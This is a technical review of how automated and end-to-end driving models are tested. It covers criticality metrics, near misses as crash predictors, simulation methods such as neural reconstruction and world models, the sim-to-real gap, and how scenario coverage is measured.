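Most metrics respond late because, as Westhofen and colleagues point out, they measure physical symptoms, such as short distances and hard braking, that typically appear near the end of the chain of causes leading to an accident. In *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues proposed a method for finding earlier causes, which the VVM project then developed further.

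The method defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. It looks for "criticality phenomena", factors associated with increased criticality, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian. It assumes that the number of relevant phenomena is manageable and that they leave traces in a growing body of data.

Experts first describe a phenomenon precisely enough for software to find it in recordings. Analysts then check whether a suitable metric tends to be worse when the phenomenon is present. If so, they draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, that ends in the metric. For a slippery road, the graph runs from the weather and the road surface through the tyres to the available braking force, and then to the brake threat number. With data on these variables, analysts can estimate how much the phenomenon itself changes the metric.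 Simply comparing the metric with and without the phenomenon could mislead them, for example because people drive more slowly on wet roads.

Babisch and colleagues looked for 166 candidate phenomena in 15,417 urban accidents from a German database and found 116 of them, according to Neurohr and colleagues. Road users' planned paths crossed in 55% of the accidents, and something blocked the view in 23%. Hard braking was associated with the highest accident risk, but people often brake hard because a situation is already dangerous, which is why the causal step is needed.

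The result supports the assumption about traces, but only for phenomena that experts had already listed, and the data came mostly from human driving. To extend the method to automated vehicles, Neurohr and colleagues distinguish three cases: perfect perception, an idealised sensor with known limits such as its field of view, and a real sensor with its software. Engineers can work out the effects of a limited field of view before any vehicle exists, but they can characterise the errors of a real sensor and its software only for a specific implementation, by generalising from errors they have observed. Most difficulties specific to an end-to-end model probably belong to this third case.

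### Whether near misses predict crashes

Selecting scenarios by near misses makes sense if near misses are related to crashes. Road engineers have long assumed they are. General Motors popularised the study of traffic conflicts in 1968, and US federal guidelines for observing them followed in the 1980s.

*From Lagging to Leading* (2026) compares large-scale hard-braking data with police-reported crashes on road segments in California and Virginia. Arora and Li's summary of this research for Google, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (2026), reports that roads with more hard braking, as recorded through Android Auto, have a significantly higher crash risk. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) likewise concludes that data from connected vehicles can give early signs of elevated risk.

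This is good evidence for deciding which roads need attention, but weaker evidence for selecting single scenes, because the studies add up the behaviour of many drivers on each road. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly argues that near-miss metrics are reliable for ranking severity but not for calculating absolute risk. Many situations with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers disagree about which values between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds indicate danger. Extreme value theory can extrapolate from near misses to crashes, but only by making hard-to-verify assumptions about the rarest events.

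*From Lagging to Leading* cites two conditions that Guo and colleagues set for using near-crashes in studies of driver distraction. Near-crashes and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. An end-to-end model may meet neither condition. Suppose it brakes late in one of every 100 cut-ins because it reacts slowly, and fails to respond in one of every 100,000 because of how the other car looks. If retraining halves the number of late reactions, near misses will fall by about half, but the crash rate may stay the same.

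### Failures without a near miss

Some failures produce no near miss. An end-to-end model can fail in the same ways as the systems in the following cases, though not all of those systems were end-to-end models.

In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla cars after 354 complaints about sudden, unexplained braking. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries at the time. None of the five metrics above would detect such braking on an empty road, because each needs a second road user. The subject vehicle's own deceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) would reveal it. But these values can be the same when a car brakes correctly for a child, so someone has to check whether there was a reason to brake.

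Breaking a traffic rule may not produce a near miss either. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after 58 reports of traffic violations, some involving cars that ran red lights. The same month, it began investigating Waymo after a robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Running a red light creates no conflict with another vehicle if the crossing road is empty. Passing a stationary bus in the next lane gives an infinite time to collision if no child is on the road. The law requires drivers to stop because a child might step out, but none of the metrics accounts for a child who is not yet on the road.

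Metrics can also miss an imminent collision if the software that supplies their input has missed an object. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry's trailer crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The collision warning gave no alert and the automatic emergency braking did not activate. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) class a missed object as a false negative. If the object list lacks the trailer, time to collision stays infinite until the impact, and a filter that uses this list discards the seconds before the crash.

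A simulator avoids this problem because it provides the exact position of every object. On the road, testers need a second, more reliable source of object positions, such as extra sensors or human annotation. For an end-to-end model, they need separate perception software in any case, since the model may not produce an object list. That software can find objects that the model misses, but it can also miss objects that the model handles well.

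When applied to recordings of human drivers, criticality metrics can also miss scenes that another driver, human or automated, would handle badly, because they measure only how dangerous the scene became with the recorded person driving. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an unusual angle, and Waymo's software predicted its movement incorrectly. A person driving behind that tow truck would probably have kept an ordinary distance, so a filter based on these metrics would have discarded the recording as harmless.

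Finally, closeness is a poor measure of difficulty. In August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi drove into wet concrete at a construction site in San Francisco and got stuck, without coming close to hitting anyone. Two cars travelling at 25 m/s each on a country road are 50 metres apart one second before they pass each other, and a metric that allows for every possible steering movement will flag this ordinary encounter. Westhofen and colleagues rejected one such metric, the worst-case time to collision, for the left turn because it could not separate harmless passing from close encounters. Closeness works better for people, who recognise most of what they see and often crash because they have too little time to react, than for a network, which may have plenty of time and still fail to recognise wet concrete.

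### Measuring the model's response

The alternative is to select scenes by what the driving software does with them. The main methods need different kinds of access.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Planner KL-divergence | A correct object list, and a planner that accepts such lists and outputs probabilities |
| Model uncertainty | Usually the network's internals, or several separately trained copies |
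| Disagreement between models | The outputs of both models for the same recording |
| Rule-violation check | The vehicle's path and independent data on lanes, signals and other road users |

Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed the planner KL-divergence in 2020 as a way to weigh detection errors by their effect on driving. They run a planner twice, with the correct object list and with the detector's list. Each run gives a probability distribution over the vehicle's future positions. The metric adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over the next few seconds. For a distribution P from the correct list and Q from the detector's list, this divergence is

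KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P / Q).

Suppose the planner only chooses between braking and continuing. With a car ahead, it brakes with probability 0.9 if the detector reports the car and 0.1 if the detector misses it, so the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. Missing a parked car behind a fence might change the braking probability only from 0.10 to 0.12, a divergence of about 0.002, although recall counts the two misses equally.

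When the planner-based metric and standard detection metrics disagreed about a scene, people sided with the planner-based metric 79% of the time. It also captures false detections that make the planner brake. But it measures only the effect of detection errors. If a planner ignores stopped school buses, its plan is the same whether or not the object list includes the bus, so the divergence is zero. The metric also can't be computed directly on an end-to-end model that accepts no object list. Testers would have to use a separate planner, which may be more or less sensitive to a missing car than the model is.

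Model uncertainty is easier to apply to end-to-end models. One common technique is to run the network several times on the same image with random parts switched off and measure how much the outputs vary. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal tested uncertainty measures on end-to-end driving networks in 2018 and found one of them promising as a warning of crashes up to five seconds ahead. Such a measure could flag a strange scene even with no other vehicle nearby. But a network can be confident when it is wrong. In a large comparison on image, text and advertising data in 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates became less reliable the more the data differed from the training data, which is when a tester most needs them.

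Comparing two models needs less access, because the tester only has to run both on the same recording and look for different plans. The DeepXplore method (Pei et al., 2017) used disagreement between networks to find thousands of errors, including images for which a driving network steered towards a guard rail. It also generated new images using the networks' internals, which a search through existing recordings does not need. Some disagreements are harmless, for instance when one model passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right.

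Two models can agree and both be wrong. If each failed in 1% of scenes and their failures were independent, both would fail in only 0.01%. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption for ordinary software in 1986 with 27 separately written programs, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two driving networks trained on similar recordings are likely to share weaknesses too, so a rule-based system or a human driver may be a more useful comparison.

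Checking for rule violations requires no access to the model. Reimann and colleagues cite several projects that have translated German traffic rules for motorways and junctions into temporal logic, the kind of formal language they themselves used for the ISO 34502 scenarios. Software can then find every recording in which a car entered a junction on a red light, whether or not anyone was nearby. The same approach can detect some unnecessary braking, since German law forbids braking hard in front of others without a compelling reason.

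However, the check depends on accurate data. If it takes its object list from the vehicle, a nonexistent obstacle on that list makes the braking look justified, and the check finds no violation if the list omits the stopped school bus. It also finds only violations of rules that someone has written in a form software can apply, and a rule against driving into wet concrete is unlikely to be among them.

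Because each method has its own gaps, developers also need to examine a random sample of the scenes their filters discard. If reviewers look at 3,000 discarded scenes and find no failure, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one discarded scene in 1,000 contains a failure they would recognise. If a filter discards 100,000 scenes a day, almost 100 of them could still contain such failures.

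## How scenarios are run on a model that drives from camera images

Once testers have chosen a concrete scenario, they have to present it to the driving software. This is easy if the software is a planner that reads an object list. At each time step, the simulator moves boxes along a map, passes their positions and speeds to the planner, and moves the subject vehicle according to the planner's output. Simulating a cut-in this way requires only a few numbers per time step.

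To run a scenario on an end-to-end model, testers have to supply camera images. Six colour cameras with 1,600 by 900 pixels each, a common set-up in research, deliver about 26 million values per time step, and the scenario's parameters determine almost none of them. The images also have to change with the model's actions, so if the model steers left, the next image must show the road from farther left. Testers can get such images from four sources.

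| Source | What the tester controls | What is invented | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed log | The choice of recording | Nothing | The images don't respond to the model |
| Game engine | Every object, the weather and the light | All surfaces, lighting and sensor noise | The images differ from real ones in ways that can change the driving |
| Neural reconstruction | The paths of the subject vehicle and of recorded vehicles | Views that no camera recorded | Far from the recorded path, very close to objects, and with pedestrians |
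| Generative world model | A starting image, a layout or a text prompt | Nearly everything | The result may not match the request or obey physics |

### Replayed logs and the motion shortcut

Replaying a log is open-loop testing. The model receives a recorded image and outputs a path, which the tester compares with the path the human driver took. The next image comes from the recording, regardless of the model's output. In closed-loop testing, the model's actions determine the next image it receives.

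The difference matters because errors accumulate. At 15 m/s, a car whose heading is wrong by one degree is 26 centimetres off course after one second and 52 after two. In closed loop, the model has to recover from that position, which may never have occurred in its training data. In open loop it doesn't have to, because the next image was recorded from the middle of the lane.

For several years, researchers compared end-to-end planners mainly in open loop on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 short city drives. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined how much the cameras contribute to these scores. They trained Ego-MLP, a small network that receives no camera images, only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and a navigation command. An earlier model of this kind, AD-MLP, also received the car's past path. UniAD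 and VAD, in the table below, were leading camera-based planners at the time.

| Planner | Average distance from the recorded path | Proposed paths that hit an object | Proposed paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
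| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

A network that receives no camera images scores about as well as the best camera-based planners on the two usual measures, shown in the second and third columns. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its planned path barely changed. When they kept the images but halved the speed reported to the model, the average distance rose to 3.19 metres.

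One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight ahead. Another is that the car's motion reflects the human driver's decisions. If the driver has begun to brake for a red light, the network can predict a stop from the deceleration, even if it can't detect the light. Likewise, in a replayed cut-in, a model may score well by continuing the braking that the human driver started.

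Li and colleagues added the measure in the last column, the share of paths that hit the road edge, and it separates the planners better. UniAD's optional collision-avoidance step reduces predicted collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raises this share from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Benchmarks that let the model drive

NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, keeps the recorded images but leaves out moments that a car could handle by holding its speed. It simulates the proposed path for four seconds among the recorded road users and scores it on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, so a path can differ from the human driver's and still score well. However, the model never receives images showing the results of its plan. NAVSIM's successor, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), adds images rendered in advance from nearby positions to test whether a model can recover from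 an error.

*Bench2Drive*, also from 2024, lets the model drive through hand-configured traffic situations in CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such traffic may not resemble real traffic. It uses digital copies of 15 junctions in Beijing, filled with 800 traffic scenes taken from roadside cameras. The other road users follow their recorded paths and do not react, because the paper considers current models of reactive traffic too immature. If the subject vehicle stops where the recorded car drove on, the car behind may run into it. *Fail2Drive* (2026), another CARLA benchmark, pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, which isolates the effect of the unfamiliar element.

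*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on NAVSIM and on three closed-loop simulators that render reconstructions of real streets. Higher scores are better in every column. The Odyssey score and the second version of the NAVSIM score have a maximum of 100, while the other two scores have a maximum of 1.

| Planner | NAVSIM (open loop) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
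| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| Lao Siji | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| openpilot | 80.5 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

The top five are within about three points of each other on NAVSIM, but their AlpaSim scores range from 0.185 to 0.907. Training explains part of this gap, because the developers of Lao Siji and py123d_garage trained them on scenes in AlpaSim. Even among the four models not trained there, openpilot has by far the lowest NAVSIM score and the highest AlpaSim score, although a rule-based layer helped by controlling its speed.

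Results also differ between the closed-loop simulators. Openpilot comes last of the six on HUGSIM, where it often stalls, and on Odyssey. Random variation is unlikely to explain the differences, since *LaWanle* (2026) repeated WA-JEPA's HUGSIM test and got a score of 0.445, against the published 0.446. A simulator can give repeatable results and still reward different driving from the other simulators and from what works on the road.

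### Neural reconstruction and NeuroNCAP

A neural reconstruction starts from a recorded drive. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network is trained to represent the colour and density of every point in the scene, until the images computed from the network match the recorded ones. Gaussian splatting, a faster alternative, represents the scene as a cloud of small, blurred, coloured ellipsoids. Either method can produce an image from a position the camera never occupied. If the reconstruction stores vehicles separately from the background, testers can remove them or send them along new paths.

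Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, use this to stage crashes that nobody could safely stage on a street. They chose 14 of the 150 nuScenes validation drives, each about 20 seconds long, and trained a NeRF on each. The test then repeats four steps:

1. The NeRF renders the camera images for the subject vehicle's current position.
2. The model under test receives the images, the vehicle's own motion and a command such as "left", and proposes a path.
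3. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration.
4. A simple model of the car's motion calculates its next position.

For each scenario, the researchers remove the moving vehicles and place one recorded vehicle so that the subject vehicle will hit it after about four seconds unless the model changes speed or steering. There are three kinds of threat. In the stationary threat, a vehicle is stopped in the lane, and the model can brake or steer around it. In the frontal threat, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane, so braking only reduces the impact and the model has to steer. In the side threat, a vehicle crosses the lane at a right angle, and the model can brake or swerve slightly to pass in front of it. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the threatening vehicle's position, angle and speed.

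A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / reference speed),

where the reference speed is the impact speed if the model does nothing. Suppose the subject vehicle approaches a stationary car at 15 m/s, starting 60 metres away. If the model brakes late and hits the car at 6 m/s, it scores 4 × (1 − 6/15) = 2.4. This is not a hard test. The careful driver in the United Nations regulation, who starts braking after 1.15 seconds, would still have about 43 metres left and would need only 2.6 m/s² to stop. Planners nevertheless crashed often in these scenarios, in ways that a later section examines.

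The simulated car has no suspension or brake delay, and the road has no bumps or loose gravel. The threatening vehicle does not react. The NeRF cannot handle rain or objects that change shape, so the scenarios include no pedestrians. Objects very close to the camera have rendering errors, which is a problem because the test is about collisions.

The small number of streets also limits scenario coverage. Reconstruction preserves many unmodelled variables that developers would have to invent in a game engine, such as worn lane markings and shop fronts. But these stay the same in every run, and the images come from only 14 drives, no matter how many runs a tester adds.

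### Generated video

A world model is a generative network trained on recorded driving to predict the next camera images, given the car's actions. Testers can request a snowstorm or a pedestrian without having a recording of the particular street, and the network generates the rest, including what the other road users do.

*DriveArena* (2024), an early closed-loop system of this kind, describes the difficulty of making simulated scenes that researchers can edit freely and that also look like real recordings. World models make scenes more realistic while keeping them editable, but testers lose exact control over the result. If a tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night, the network may generate a dry afternoon with cars. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 360 requests to DriveArena, of which 304 produced complete runs. The next section returns to how testers should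 count such runs.

The training recordings also contain very few crashes and little bad steering, so the network has few examples of their consequences to learn from. It may, for instance, generate a neighbouring car that always moves aside.

Generated video can be slow to produce. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.4 hours on one graphics processor for 5.4 seconds of six-camera video. *FlowSim* (2026) predicts the internal numbers that a planner's image encoder would have produced and feeds them to the rest of the planner, without generating images. Each step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds, which is fast enough for large test campaigns, but the encoder does not run on the simulated scenes. If a strange paint job would cause an encoder error, the test reveals this only if FlowSim has learned to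 reproduce that error.

The companies with the largest fleets say they have gone further. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2025 that the company tests new driving models in a neural simulator, trained on fleet data, that generates all the car's camera views in response to the model's actions. In December 2025, Wayve presented its world model GAIA-3 as an evaluation tool that can replay a real drive with the subject vehicle on a different path. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo says the model generates camera and lidar data and can create events its fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado. These are the developers' own claims, and outside researchers cannot repeat the tests because the tools are proprietary.

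### How well simulated failures match real ones

The most informative public comparison uses a model car. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove the car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the tests in a game-engine copy of the rooms. They also tested two hybrids. In one, the real car moves but its software receives simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects inserted.

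The end-to-end model learned to steer from real camera images of the first room. The modular system detects obstacles with a depth sensor. The table shows how many of the runs failed, out of the total.

| System and test | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
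| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3/3 | 0/3 | Not tested | 3/3 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | 0/3 | Not tested | 0/3 |

For the end-to-end model, simulation produced failures with the hard obstacles that did not occur in reality, and it produced none of the failures that did occur in the unfamiliar room. Using a real car with simulated images did not help, so the errors probably came from the images rather than the simulated steering or brakes. The researchers could confirm the cause directly for the modular system, because the real car completed all eight runs when they gave its planner the exact obstacle positions. They could not do this with the end-to-end model, which has no separate input for obstacle positions.

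Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row. But each run needs a real vehicle in a real place, so the method loses most of the speed of simulation. The study is also small, with no moving traffic, and its two systems differ in their sensors as well as their architecture.

In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) tested an end-to-end steering model on a full-size car on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. The real car completed all three runs. In CARLA, the model failed all three after little more than a fifth of the route. With images from Gaussian splatting, it completed all three, but 67.3% of its recorded positions lay outside the corridor the researchers had defined around the real drives, by about half a metre on average.

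This is good evidence that game-engine images can cause false failures. The real car never failed, so the comparison doesn't test whether reconstruction reproduces true failures. Three passes out of three are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability as high as 63%.

Other researchers measure the sensor gap directly by giving a model real and rendered images of the same scene. *RealEngine* (2025) reports a difference of about 1% in planning scores. Ljungbergh and colleagues found that with rendered images, VAD's average error three seconds ahead rose from 1.01 to 1.16 metres, and UniAD's from 1.16 to 1.24. These comparisons are open-loop and stay on the recorded route, where reconstruction works best. The motion shortcut weakens them further, because if a planner's path hardly changes when its images are blank, it will hardly change when they are rendered, however poor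 the rendering is.

Detection scores are more useful here because they depend on the images. UniAD's score was almost the same on both kinds of image (0.490 and 0.489), while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. In the closed-loop scenarios, where the viewpoints were new, the two models still detected the threatening vehicle 83% to 100% of the time at 5 to 15 metres.

Rankings may transfer from simulation to real vehicles better than failure rates do. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports that the order of several learned driving methods in simulation foreshadowed their results on a full-size vehicle, although even the best method completed only 8 of 30 episodes in the harder simulated stage. A correct ranking helps a developer choose between two versions, but an authority can't use it to determine how often the vehicle will crash.

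### Telling an artefact from a weakness

A crash in one of these simulators is evidence that the model fails on that sequence of images, with that controller and that simulated car. It does not establish that the real vehicle would crash, which is harder to infer when failures are rare. Suppose the real vehicle would crash in one of every 1,000 runs of a scenario, and the simulator reproduces 90% of these crashes but adds a false one in 1% of the other runs. In 100,000 runs, the simulator would produce 90 true crashes and 999 false ones. Fewer than one in ten of the simulated crashes would be true, and the estimated failure rate would be about 11 times the true rate.

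The easiest check is whether the run was physically possible. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports that a learned controller's stunt turn reached about 4.9 g in simulation, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. When the real car made the same turn, its peak rotation speed was less than a fifth of the simulated one. Gao and colleagues found a subtler error in AlpaSim. When a planned path required more braking than the car was capable of, the simulator's controller tried to follow the path by steering, and the car spun. This happened in 32 of 433 scenes, and a tester who looked only at the scores would have blamed the driving model.

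A second check is whether the model detected the threat. Seyam and colleagues checked every NeuroNCAP collision of the planner DiffusionDrive and found that it had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of them, so an unrecognisable rendering of the vehicle is unlikely to have caused most of these crashes. But rendering errors could still alter the many features that the planning part of the network receives besides the detected objects. The check is also impossible for a model that outputs only a path.

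Testers can also repeat the crash in another simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for failures of lane-keeping systems in two simulators at once. On average, 70% of the failures they found this way also occurred in the other simulators in their study, against 47% of those found by searching a single simulator. But all their simulators use computer graphics, so a model trained on real images may fail in each of them for the same wrong reason, as the steering model in Munich might have done. A second simulator is a stronger check if it produces its images differently, for example by reconstruction instead of a game engine.

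For a crash that survives these checks, the remaining step is a proving ground, with a soft dummy car or with mixed reality.

Passes are harder to check than failures, because there are far more of them and they contain no event to investigate. The model car in the unfamiliar room passed every simulated run and failed every real one, and nothing in the simulated runs would have prompted anyone to look. Developers therefore have to repeat a random sample of passes with the real vehicle, just as they have to check a random sample of the scenes that a filter discards. About 300 repeats without a crash would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 100 simulated passes would end in a crash with the real vehicle. The claim would cover only the kinds of streets, light and vehicles in the sample.

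## How scenario coverage is measured and what the argument from it assumes

A developer who has run thousands of scenarios still has to decide whether they were enough. The usual answer is a coverage figure, the share of a defined scenario space that a set of tests or recordings has reached. But "95% coverage" can be an answer to any of three questions:

- Does the catalogue cover the operational design domain?
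- Do the tests cover the catalogue?
- Does recorded driving fall inside the catalogue?

Suppose a developer's catalogue consists of the 24 traffic scenarios in ISO 34502 on dry roads, and the developer tests all of them. The tests then cover the whole catalogue, but the catalogue does not cover the ODD if the ODD includes rain. The catalogue also omits some recorded driving if the fleet has recorded a car driving the wrong way.

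*Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) examined 26 publications and found that the most common measure was requirements coverage, which is based on the system's written requirements. Only eight used scenario coverage. Another six used situation coverage, which Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed in 2015. They argued that a useful measure must be a percentage, and that 100% must be achievable in practice. This rules out miles driven and the number of concrete scenarios, since neither has an upper limit. Most of the measures below therefore count categories.

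### Whether the catalogue covers the domain

An ODD description yields tags, such as "truck" or "slower vehicle". The first measure proposed by de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, checks whether the database has enough scenarios with each tag in each scenario category:

tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(tag, category)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

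Here N is the number of scenarios in that category with that tag, and n is the number the developer wants. The sum runs over all combinations of category and tag. Scenarios beyond n do not count, so extra scenarios of ordinary car-following cannot make up for too few cut-ins.

De Gelder and colleagues applied the measure to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, using ten scenario categories and 18 tags. All 180 combinations occurred at least ten times, so coverage is 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, coverage calculated from their counts is 96.6%. This average does not show that the shortfall comes from only nine combinations, eight of which involve the subject vehicle changing lanes. For example, the database has only 13 scenarios in which the subject vehicle merges into an occupied lane while another vehicle moves to the left.

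The 18 tags describe the types, positions, speeds and movements of vehicles. None describes weather or light, so the database could have reached 100% without containing any scenarios in rain. De Gelder and colleagues suggest calculating coverage of such conditions separately, with tags from ISO 34504. They also note that 100% is not always a sensible target, since another car can hardly cut in on a single-lane road.

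Even scenarios that completely match the ODD can miss conditions that a vehicle meets outside it. The conditions the vehicle actually meets are its target operational domain, and de Gelder and colleagues leave open how to measure the difference between that domain and the ODD.

### Whether the tests cover the catalogue

For the second question, Schallau and colleagues divide the number of scenario classes that occurred by the number that could occur:

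class coverage = observed classes / possible classes

In Schallau and colleagues' T-junction example, the subject vehicle turns left or drives straight on, there is oncoming traffic or none, and a pedestrian crosses or doesn't. These three features make 2³ = 8 classes, so one recorded left turn covers one class, or 12.5%. When there are more features, they arrange the features in a tree, which excludes combinations such as a lane change on a single-lane road. Formulas in temporal logic then assign each recorded segment to a class. For instance, a segment counts as driving through a junction if the vehicle is in the junction for at least 80% of the time steps.

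The test used 1,104 hours of simulated city traffic, cut into 113,767 segments. All the figures in the table come from these recordings.

| Features in the tree | Class coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads and lanes | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

Coverage falls as the tree combines more features, so a coverage percentage means little without a list of those features. True coverage may be somewhat higher, because the tree can still include classes that cannot occur.

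The full tree leaves 3,702 classes unseen, too many to inspect. Schallau and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found only five, including a yield sign in heavy traffic. The simulator's three maps contain a single junction with a yield sign, on a small side road, so running longer simulations on these maps would be an inefficient way to observe that combination.

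Class coverage also does not reflect how common each class is. In the tree with 48% coverage, 15 classes accounted for three quarters of the segments, while about 190 classes never occurred. By the rule of three, a class absent from 113,767 independent segments probably occurs less than once in 38,000 segments. All 190 together would then make up at most about 0.5% of the simulated traffic, so the recordings cover about half of the classes but probably more than 99% of that traffic. A developer should report both figures, since the missing classes may contain most of the dangerous situations.

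### Pairs of values

According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, coverage analysis usually considers one factor at a time, or combinations of two or three. Testing every combination of all the factors would take too many tests. Ten factors with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. The same factors form only 45 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125 value pairs. Each test covers 45 of these, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests, and a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

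However, the same attributes have 120 × 125 = 15,000 combinations of three values, and each test covers 120 of them. Fifty tests can therefore cover at most 6,000, or 40%. The same fifty tests can cover 100% of pairs, but only about 0.0005% of full combinations.

None of these percentages shows how many tests are enough. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (Amersbach and Winner, 2019) derives a target by calculating how many scenarios correspond to the distance that a mileage-based proof requires. It estimates that this is about ten times as many as developers could feasibly simulate. Deriving the target this way gives it a clear basis, but also carries over the assumptions of the mileage calculation.

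### Counting tests that a generator invented

A generated test may not contain what the tester requested. Cui and colleagues handle this in WM-Cov by counting coverage more than once. They divide the conditions of interest into bins, such as "pedestrian crossing at night in rain", and calculate

realised coverage = requested bins that occurred / requested bins

valid coverage = requested bins with valid evidence / requested bins

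A run is valid evidence if it is plausible, does not repeat an earlier failure and does not result from a simulator error. Suppose a tester requests ten bins and eight occur, but two of those eight contain only implausible traffic. Realised coverage is then 80% and valid coverage is 60%.

Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to DriveArena, in which 97% of the five-second runs and 72% of the 7.5-second runs were complete. In one group of 15 requests, the planner never returned a response. Cui and colleagues count that group as a failure of the test chain because it contains no driving to judge.

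A separate experiment shows that selecting events for coverage alone can yield mostly artefacts. From a pool of 1,219 events in a traffic simulator, 690 of which were artefacts, the researchers selected 100 in several ways. Selecting only for coverage gave one of the two highest coverage scores, 0.243, but the selection contained 58 artefacts and 17 valid failures. WM-Cov's own rule, which also rewards danger and realism and penalises artefacts, reached a coverage of 0.229 with 99 valid failures and no artefacts. That result is partly built in, because the rule penalises the same artefacts that the experiment counts, so the poor result for coverage alone is the more useful finding.

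Cui and colleagues also propose that testing can end once recent runs add almost no valid coverage and no new types of failure, and the estimated failure probability has a narrow enough uncertainty interval. This rule is sensible for managing a budget, but runs may stop producing new coverage or failures because the generator has little variety left, even though real traffic has more.

### Whether recorded driving falls inside the catalogue

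For the third question, de Gelder and colleagues start with time. If M(t) is the number of catalogue scenarios in progress at time t, then

time coverage = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of time steps)

With n = 1, this is the share of time during which at least one scenario is in progress, which was about 75% in the highD recordings. The rest of the time, the subject vehicle was alone or the vehicles around it were doing something outside the ten categories. Adding a "no vehicle ahead" category raises the figure to 100%. Two categories as vague as "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also raise it to 100%, so a developer could easily reach full coverage without describing anything useful.

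A measure based on road users is harder to satisfy in this way:

actor coverage = relevant road users with a main role in some scenario / all relevant road users

For vehicles directly ahead in the same lane, actor coverage was 100% within 10 metres but lower at greater distances, because the ten categories have no role for the car in front of the lead car. Vehicles two lanes away had no role either. Another variant calculates the share of each relevant road user's relevant time that it spends in a scenario, then averages these shares across all relevant road users. This reveals cases where a car has a role while it is far away but not when it comes close.

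All these measures depend on correct recordings and labels. Coverage can still be 100% if a road user's path is missing from the data. De Gelder and colleagues treat this as a completeness problem, for which they have no measure yet. Coverage also rises if software wrongly detects scenarios.

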